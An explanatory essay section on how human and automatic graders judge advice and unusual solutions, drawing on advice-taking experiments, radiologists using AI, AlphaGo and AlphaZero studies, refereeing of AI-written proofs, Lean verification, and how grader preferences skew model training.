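Students who knew more gave advice less weight, particularly when it was far from their own estimate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the computer generated advice by adding years to a student's estimate or subtracting them, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. The more knowledgeable students gave the helpful advice an average weight of 0.31 and the unhelpful advice 0.23. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they avoided errors mostly by resisting all advice, so they lost much of the benefit of the helpful advice.

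### Why people prefer their own answer

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Two rival explanations are that people overrate their own ability and that they start from their first estimate and don't move far enough from it.

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested these explanations by swapping the labels, much as in the experiment where people rejected their own arguments. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw each of their answers beside another person's. For one country, the "other person's" answer was really their own, and the answer labelled as theirs was a number they had never given. The 76 people who didn't notice the switch gave what they took to be advice an average weight of 0.39, so on average they favoured the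 false number over their own estimate. They shouldn't have done this if they were relying on their original reasons.

Participants in the same experiment gave genuine advice a lower weight, 0.23. Remembered reasons could explain the difference, but so could repetition, because the supposed advice was a number participants had already given. When both numbers were the participant's own earlier answers, one of them for a different country, the weight fell to 0.26.

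People might also invent reasons for whatever answer they think is theirs. Trouche and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people to hurry, and people still gave the supposed advice little weight (0.22). But the hurried group took 5.4 seconds per answer instead of 6.3, so they probably had nearly as much time to think of a reason.

Overrating oneself doesn't explain everything either. Trouche and colleagues cite research by Soll and Mannes in which people overrated themselves, but gave advice too little weight even after the researchers allowed for this. The third explanation, staying close to a starting point, is harder to dismiss. Trouche and colleagues doubt it because the effect of a starting point usually fades quickly, while people favour their earlier estimates even after doing other tasks. But their participants saw the supposed first answer again just before giving the final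 one, so it could have served as a fresh starting point.

Some researchers suggest that people have evolved to be wary of what others tell them unless they have reason to trust the speaker or hear a good argument. If so, a grader may resist a bare answer much more than one that comes with an explanation.

### When the other answer comes first

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students for the dates of 100 historical events. Some students saw an adviser's estimate before making their own, and others saw it afterwards. All the students then judged how likely the true date was to fall within a certain range around the adviser's estimate. This is close to grading, because they were judging somebody else's answer.

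In the first experiment, students who saw the adviser's estimate before answering gave it, on average, a 53% chance of being right, compared with 48% for those who answered first. The adviser's range contained the true date only 18.5% of the time. Both groups were too trusting, and the group that saw the estimate first probably placed much of its extra trust in wrong answers. Koehler and Beauregard don't give separate figures for right and wrong estimates, so these students may have become more lenient, worse at telling right estimates from wrong ones, or both.

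A later experiment suggests how this happened. Students who had seen the adviser's estimate had to say what they would have guessed without it. These guesses were a median of 20 years from the adviser's, compared with 55 for students who hadn't seen the estimate. The students who had seen it couldn't set it aside, and they took the closeness of the two estimates as a sign that the adviser was right. This false agreement statistically accounted for all of their extra confidence. A grader who reads a solution and thinks "I would have done it that way" may be making the same mistake.

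*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports nearly the opposite result from five studies. People who received typical advice before forming an opinion tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. In one of the studies, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph (Association for Psychological Science, *Some Advice on Advice*). Those who got the advice before seeing the photograph trusted it less than those who guessed first.

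The two results may differ because first guesses agreed with the advice more often in one study than in the other. Rader and colleagues used other people's median guess as the advice, and most people can roughly judge an age from a photograph, so many first guesses must have been close to the advice. People who noticed a match trusted the advice more. Koehler and Beauregard's students knew little about most of the dates, and their unaided guesses were typically 50 years or more from the adviser's, so they seldom had this reason to trust the advice.

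Another study by Rader and colleagues tested good and bad advice on 1,232 people. The bad advice might give a 40-year-old man's age as 20 or 60. People who saw bad advice first stayed too close to it, and people who saw good advice first moved too far from it. Those who guessed first were more accurate in both cases, so they did not reject more of the good advice. Seeing advice either before or after guessing was better than getting none.

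But a judge can have an answer in mind without writing it down. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) had people estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some participants knew which food it was, while others saw only a letter in place of its name and had to rely entirely on the other people's estimates.

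| What people knew and did | Average error in calories |
|---|---|
| Knew the food and gave a first estimate | 76.2 |
| Knew the food and gave no first estimate | 76.0 |
| Didn't know the food | 66 |

Knowing the food made people less accurate, because they favoured the estimates that seemed right to them. A simple average of all the estimates would have been better still. Asking for a first estimate made no difference. The top two rows come from separate experiments with slightly different amounts of advice, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people form an opinion as soon as they read the question. A grader has to know the problem, so reading the solution before trying to solve it won't make them neutral.

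### Radiologists with an AI system

Experts may behave differently from students guessing at dates and calories. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI system gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight made their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists.

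| | Saw the AI's findings from the start | Made a diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least. Every answer was either "present" or "absent", so a radiologist who was wrong when the AI was right had rejected a correct answer, and one who was right when the AI was wrong had avoided an error. When radiologists diagnosed first, they rejected four more of every 100 wrong AI answers and two more of every 100 correct ones.

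If agreeing with the AI counts as accepting its answer, d' is about 2.1 for radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start and 2.0 for those who diagnosed first, and c is about −0.7 and −0.6 respectively. Diagnosing first apparently made the radiologists slightly less inclined to accept the AI's answers, but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With 19 people, these small differences could be due to chance.

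On these figures, diagnosing first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. If accepting a wrong answer did five times as much harm as refusing a right one, diagnosing first would be worthwhile once the AI was wrong about 9% of the time. Accepting a wrong answer may also be the more harmful mistake for graders whose main job is to catch a model's errors.

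The radiologists who diagnosed first changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where it had differed from the AI's. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of all findings. They were right 90% of the time and the AI 94%, which implies that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists rarely reconsidered because reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort. Avoiding that effort is different from misjudging the AI's answer, since someone who barely looks at an answer hasn't really judged it.

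Overall, both groups wanted a second opinion from a colleague on about 1% of findings. But when radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had diagnosed first wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% among those who had seen the AI's findings from the start. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the figures were 3% for those who had diagnosed first and 1% for the others. Radiologists who had diagnosed first therefore seem to have been less worried by disagreement with the AI and less reassured by agreement. Diagnosing first didn't take longer, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray.

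Earlier experiments on AI advice with non-experts also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe one in which predicting before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved accuracy, one in which it made no difference, and one in which it led people to accept fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Whether graders should solve the problem first

These experiments leave out the method used to reach an answer, which is what matters most for a mental set. An estimate of a date has no method that could be familiar or unfamiliar, and the radiologists' AI gave a confidence level without any reasoning. Weight on advice is also undefined in the case of greatest interest, where two different methods give the same answer. If a grader counts 99 matches and then reads an argument from elimination that also gives 99, the distance between the two answers is zero and the formula divides by zero, so it can't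 be used to measure whether the grader likes the argument.

Worked solutions also differ from estimates in ways that could reduce the bias. Unlike a bare estimate of when the Suez Canal opened, a solution has steps that a reader can check, and it gives the reasons that Yaniv's students lacked. In the puzzle about Paul and Linda, adding an argument to the right answer doubled the share of people who accepted it. However, averaging two estimates usually improves accuracy, but nobody can average a valid proof and an invalid one, so the advice to give other people's answers more weight doesn't apply to grading.

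The case for solving first is strongest when the grader can probably solve the problem correctly and many of the supplied solutions are wrong. The grader then has an answer that the supplied one couldn't have influenced. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. A grader who rejects the solution just because the answers differ behaves like the people who kept $10 as the price of the ball without testing $5. Requiring the grader to identify the faulty step before rejecting a solution would guard against this. Fogliato and colleagues similarly propose that radiologists who overrule a confident AI on a critical finding should have to write down their reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion.

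A second opinion helps most if it is independent, but it may be less so if the person asking for it has already solved the problem. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for advice, which can influence the adviser. A grader who refers a disputed solution to a colleague should therefore pass on the problem and the solution without revealing their own answer.

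If graders often can't solve the problem, solving first is more likely to leave them with a wrong answer to defend. They might do better to read the solution first and check it step by step, although this would make them more prone to the false sense of agreement that Koehler and Beauregard found.

Solving the problem first might make an expert less fair to an unfamiliar method, though none of this shows that it does. A grader who has just used the usual method has practiced it once more, like Luchins's students with the water jars. But reading the solution first might not prevent this unfairness. The chess experts all saw the smothered mate as soon as they looked at the board, and an expert grader may likewise think of the usual method while still reading the question.

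## Experts judging unusual solutions from AI systems

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol played a five-game match against DeepMind's program AlphaGo, while professional players explained the moves to a live audience. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game resembled a standard move called a shoulder hit but was farther from the edge of the board than usual. Blay (2016) wrote during the match, in *Some questions after move 37*, that the commentators thought it must be a mistake, and that Lee left the room and took 15 minutes to reply.

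The commentators soon changed their minds. A contributor to the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* remembers them going from "misclick" to "I don't understand" to "this is known to be bad", and finally to acceptance. Not everyone doubted the move at first. Google Arts & Culture quotes one commentator: "I think we're seeing an original move". Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and was now advising its developers, needed about ten seconds to see how the move connected with the stones already on the board.

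The comment "This is known to be bad" sounds most like a mental set. Players learn that a shoulder hit so far from the edge gives the opponent too much territory, and some commentators apparently applied that rule before they saw the move's purpose. But the rule exists because such moves are usually bad, so a strict first verdict was reasonable. The move also came without reasons, like the bare statement that the ball costs $5, but nobody could check it with simple arithmetic.

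Move 37 is weak evidence because it is a single move. People remember it because it turned out well, and have forgotten the strange moves by other programs that commentators rightly called mistakes. Without a record of those moves, we can't tell whether commentators are generally too strict with strange moves. It is also unclear why they changed their minds about move 37. AlphaGo had already won the first game and went on to win the second and third, so they may have come to trust the program without understanding the move.

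### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of how top players respond to a machine's ideas. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it passed over. They kept patterns that helped to teach a weaker version of the program and were more characteristic of its games than of human ones. They then found positions in which each pattern applied.

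Four grandmasters, all past or present holders of world championship titles, took part in three phases. They first tried to solve chess positions unaided, usually four for each of three or four patterns. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions with the same patterns. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

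| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score increased from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 patterns, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 positions per pattern. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit these counts would give at least 0.32. Even at 0.32, the average gain would be more than twice the standard error. But no comparison group studied other positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves.

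The second phase is the closest to judging, because the players commented on AlphaZero's solutions. In one position, a grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then to e3. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn is not on h6. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6".

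In another position, AlphaZero's plan included pushing a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the first move of the plan "useful" and the pawn push "not natural", but did not say the push was bad. Other comments included "something new" and "very nice idea which is hard to spot". An expert can evidently find a solution strange and still accept it.

However, the players had good reason to accept these moves. They knew that AlphaZero was stronger than any human, and they saw its calculations as well as its moves. None of the supplied lines was deliberately faulty, so the players' reactions, like those of the twelve chess experts who saw both mates, can't be used to calculate sensitivity or a criterion.

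*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the last phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The researchers suspect that familiar strategies still had more influence on the final choice. In one position, a grandmaster considered pushing a pawn to a4 but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero's line continues with two more pushes of the same pawn, the idea being that the rook is now badly placed.

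This resembles the specialists who thought of a pawn push and discarded it. In both cases, the players were judging their own ideas, and nobody had told them that the move came from a stronger player. Matching AlphaZero is also an imperfect test of judgment because AlphaZero assumes perfect play by both sides, while people often choose a safer or simpler move that is nearly as good in practice. Some of the "wrong" choices may therefore have been sensible.

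### Right answers that graders marked wrong

An expert can also reject a correct AI answer for a reason unrelated to its method, such as an error in the expert's own solution. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them. The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues first thought several of these answers were wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every case, the corrected answer agreed with Astra's.

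These false rejections came from wrong reference answers, not from an unusual method. The grading compared only final answers, so no grader had judged Astra's method. The problems were also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result with known techniques. A mental set may have caused some of the specialists' mistakes, for example if they reused a step from an earlier calculation in a case where it no longer held. But they would have made those mistakes while solving the problems, not while judging Astra's solutions.

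Wrong reference answers can cause many correct solutions to be rejected. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 86 of 98 rejections in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. In a second benchmark, on condensed matter physics, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors. A high rate of false rejection is therefore not evidence of a mental set until someone has checked the reference answers.

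Checks like these can also miss errors that the model and the specialist share. Researchers usually recheck a reference answer because a strong model disagrees with it, and they have no such reason when both make the same mistake.

### Human referees and AI-written proofs

Referees grading a proof must judge the method as well as the result, so a preference for familiar methods has more opportunity to affect their verdict. In First Proof, a recent test of this kind, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a round that ran from March to June 2026. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on one of the participating AI systems, reports that the referees judged that system's proofs correct, apart from minor revisions, on six of the ten problems.

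The next round had five systems and ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 30 experts reviewed the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees scored each proof's correctness from −1 to 1. A system passed a problem if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, and the five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 problems. Separate marks are a useful safeguard because they let a referee criticise how a proof reads without calling it wrong.

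These results show how often referees accepted proofs, but not how often they were right to do so, because the referees' verdict is the only standard of correctness. A test of mental set would need data on false rejections and false acceptances for each type of method, and no study from 2026 appears to report them.

The referees' disagreements give some idea of how uncertain the verdicts are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the 39 proofs from the second round to test automatic checkers. It excluded one system's proofs, which contained many errors, and any others on which the referees disagreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. Four systems had attempted ten problems each, and the only missing proof was ProofCouncil's. If the excluded system submitted all ten, the referees disagreed in some way about 13 of the remaining 29.

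*IMProofBench* (2025) comes closer to explaining such disagreements. Several mathematicians graded AI solutions to the same 18 research-level questions, giving 144 comparisons between two graders. The two graders agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% on whether the solution contained faulty logic and 69% on whether it showed mathematical insight. In some disagreements, the second grader had marked a solution wrong because it cited a result the grader didn't know existed.

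That false rejection doesn't require a mental set, because the grader didn't know the cited result and a reference to it could have filled the gap. A set would be responsible only if the grader knew the result, or had it explained, and still resisted the proof because it didn't follow the usual route. Unusual proofs are probably more likely to cite results from outside a grader's field, so unfamiliarity and a mental set will often occur together.

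Grading instructions can make judges strict with unfamiliar work even when the judges themselves have no bias against it. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) told judges to mark a proof incorrect if it cited a nonexistent or "unpopular" theorem that they couldn't immediately find online. This rule is understandable because language models sometimes invent references, but it also fails a proof that relies on a real but obscure theorem, even if the judge fully understands the proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) instead told its experts to judge whether an argument was sound, not whether it resembled a reference solution, and to give full credit for new methods. When two experts disagreed, a third decided.

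### Automatic graders that prefer the expected method

Researchers have described a preference for expected methods more clearly in automatic graders than in human ones, because human experts can check the automatic graders' verdicts. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers examined an AI system's grading of 3,851 student answers and found about 11% of its evaluations incorrect. Apart from trouble reading the handwriting, the system's most notable errors were taking off too many marks for valid methods that weren't in its marking guide and being too generous to answers that followed the expected steps but reasoned incorrectly.

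A human grader who made both kinds of error might be applying a lower standard to familiar-looking work, or attending to the outline of a solution at the expense of its reasoning. Telling these explanations apart would require acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers of each type, but the 11% combines all the errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that its automatic grader was sometimes "overly punitive for unconventional yet correct solutions", although the grader's scores generally matched those of human experts well.

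*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) shows how comparison with a reference proof can cause such an error. An AI judge compared AI-written proofs of propositions from Euclid with those in Thomas Heath's edition and flagged 29 as wrong. Two experts confirmed 26 of these and reversed three. In the reversed cases, Heath's proof also covered cube numbers, which the statement given to the AI didn't mention. The judge had treated cube numbers as a missing case, although the AI had proved the full statement it was given.

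Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard for evaluating AI judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges and a human grader disagreed about 121 of 1,000 proofs. Another model, which didn't know either verdict, reviewed 40 of the disputed proofs and agreed with the human on 22. Some disputes were about what a proof may assume, such as whether it can cite a classical theorem without proving it, and graders who understand a proof equally well can disagree about that.

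### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker removes much of this uncertainty. In Lean, the best-known one, people or AI systems write a mathematical statement and its proof in a programming language, and a program checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true. The check doesn't depend on how familiar the method is, so a strange proof passes as readily as a routine one.

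People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) gives an example where the two differed. One problem concerned the equation 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), which holds when 12x leaves the same remainder as 9 on division by 15. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2, such as 2, 7 and 12. One participant correctly stated and proved in Lean that every solution has this form, but left out the other half of the problem, which was to show that every number of this form is a solution.

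This became a practical question on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are easier to check than others. For a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, the statement took nine lines and used a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so an expert can check it without following the 199-page proof.

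A formal proof can also correct a false belief that would otherwise mislead a judge. Quanta Magazine describes an AI-found construction of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. An expert who trusted that paper would have had good reason to look for a mistake in the construction. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that the formal version was making mathematicians confident of the result, but that they had only just begun to digest the proof.

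### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

One of the results in OpenAI's release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. It concerns large systems of equations xᵢ − xⱼ = b, where the two sides need only leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime number. The conjecture says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy 1% is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody expects a fast method to exist.

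Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Earlier attempts to prove it had relied on two established codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. These codes are ways of writing a proposed solution with so much redundancy that a few spot checks will probably expose a bad one. Moshkovitz therefore had to judge a successful method after years of experience with methods that didn't quite work.

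In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent him that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof using another code, which she described as natural. She complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, and that it cited earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results.

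A referee might give these points as reasons to reject a proof. But Lean had already verified this one, so they could only be criticisms of the writing or the approach. Moshkovitz didn't call the result false, and she wrote that there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". We can't know what her verdict would have been without the Lean proof, so the case is a poor test of whether a mental set can cause an expert to reject a valid argument. It does illustrate how formal verification can prevent such a rejection.

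She spent the following weeks studying the proof with GPT-6 Astra, several other specialists and Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In less than four weeks, she went from calling the code alien to naming it after one that she and her colleagues already knew. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reproduces the summary of a lecture she gave in early November. There she calls the main innovation "Hadamard with a noise test" and offers other specialists her own "mental map" of the proof.

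That change suggests that some of the strangeness came from the presentation and some from lack of time. Lean can't be used to judge whether the approach is a good one. Moshkovitz's hope for a more natural proof could reflect attachment to the codes she knew, or it could be sound mathematical judgment, since a simpler proof is often easier to understand and to use elsewhere.

An expert may also find something familiar in a solution that others consider strange. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that two of OpenAI's proofs used a favourite trick of his in problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer recognized the method but not its use, so calling a solution simply familiar or unfamiliar would miss part of what an expert is reacting to. Recognizing his own idea may also have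 made him more generous.

### Research proposals that nobody can prove right

Experts often disagree about whether an idea is worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE* to test how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

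Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% overall afterward, while chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, in which case it reached 68%.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues put experts' accuracy on them at 77%. They included a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. The best AI model's choices matched the benchmark's preferences 60% of the time.

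Baig and colleagues did not sort the proposals by how unusual they were, so their results neither support nor rule out a mental set. The results do show that one would be hard to detect, because when experts barely agree about proposals in general, a few low scores for an unusual one could easily be chance. High agreement wouldn't prove the experts right either, because researchers with the same training might all undervalue the same unfamiliar idea.

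*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts reviewed some of the proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in none of the human papers received the worst ratings. The paper interprets this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked.

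The experts may have been right to rate the unfamiliar proposals low, since most ideas that nobody pursues are probably not very good. But experts with a strong preference for familiar directions would have given the same ratings. Hiding the author prevents bias against AI, but not against unfamiliar ideas. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to carry out some low-rated and some high-rated proposals and compare the results.

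### How graders' errors affect training

A grader's small preference can become a large skew in the solutions of a model trained on the grader's verdicts. Suppose graders accept 90% of correct solutions that use the usual method, but only 70% of those that use an unusual one. Suppose also that the model produces both kinds equally often before training.

In a common form of training, the developer rewards the model for answers that graders would accept, but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this training multiplies the original share of each kind of answer by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the reward has more influence. If the reward for each kind of solution is its acceptance rate and β is 0.1, then

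usual: exp(0.9/0.1) = exp(9) ≈ 8,103

unusual: exp(0.7/0.1) = exp(7) ≈ 1,097

The usual method is now about 7.4 times as common as the unusual one, so the split has gone from even to about 88 to 12. All the solutions were correct, and the graders accepted most of each kind.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Usual method after training | Unusual method after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |
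| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |

The outcome also depends on how often the model used the unusual method at first. With β at 0.1, a model that started at 10% would end up at about 1.5%.

The calculation assumes that training reaches this ideal result and that nothing else in the reward favours either method. It also assumes that every solution of a given kind earns that kind's average acceptance rate as its reward. That is plausible if the developer first trains a second model to predict graders' verdicts, and this model learns that graders tend to prefer the usual method. If the developer instead trains the AI system to imitate the solutions that graders accepted, one round gives a split of 90 to 70, or about 56 to 44. Further rounds strengthen the preference, and if the acceptance rates stay the same, eight rounds also produce a split of about 88 to 12.

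The remedy depends on why the graders reject more of the unusual solutions. Suppose they accept 30% of wrong solutions that use the usual method. With unusual solutions, they could match either the strict grader in the earlier signal detection example, who accepts 10% of wrong solutions, or the undiscerning one, who accepts 30%.

A developer might respond by asking the graders to be more lenient with unusual solutions until they accept 90% of the correct ones. The signal detection model used throughout gives the effect on wrong solutions:

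| Graders' fault with unusual solutions | Wrong ones accepted before | Wrong ones accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard too high | 10% | 30% |
| Poor discrimination | 30% | 59% |

In the first row, leniency solves the problem because the graders now treat both methods alike. In the second, it makes them accept more than half of the wrong unusual solutions, so training would encourage the model to produce bad arguments with novel methods. Adding a fixed bonus of 0.2 to the reward for every unusual solution would restore the even split among correct solutions, but wrong unusual ones would get the same bonus.

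Graders whose standard is too high need different instructions, such as *QEDBENCH*'s rule that a sound new method earns full credit, or a separate mark for correctness. Graders who can't tell good unusual solutions from bad ones need help with the content, so a developer could ask the model to spell out more steps or send the solution to someone who knows the method. If a formal proof is available, a proof checker can decide whether the solution is valid. The graders' preference for a method then affects training only if they also score the proof for qualities such as clarity or elegance.
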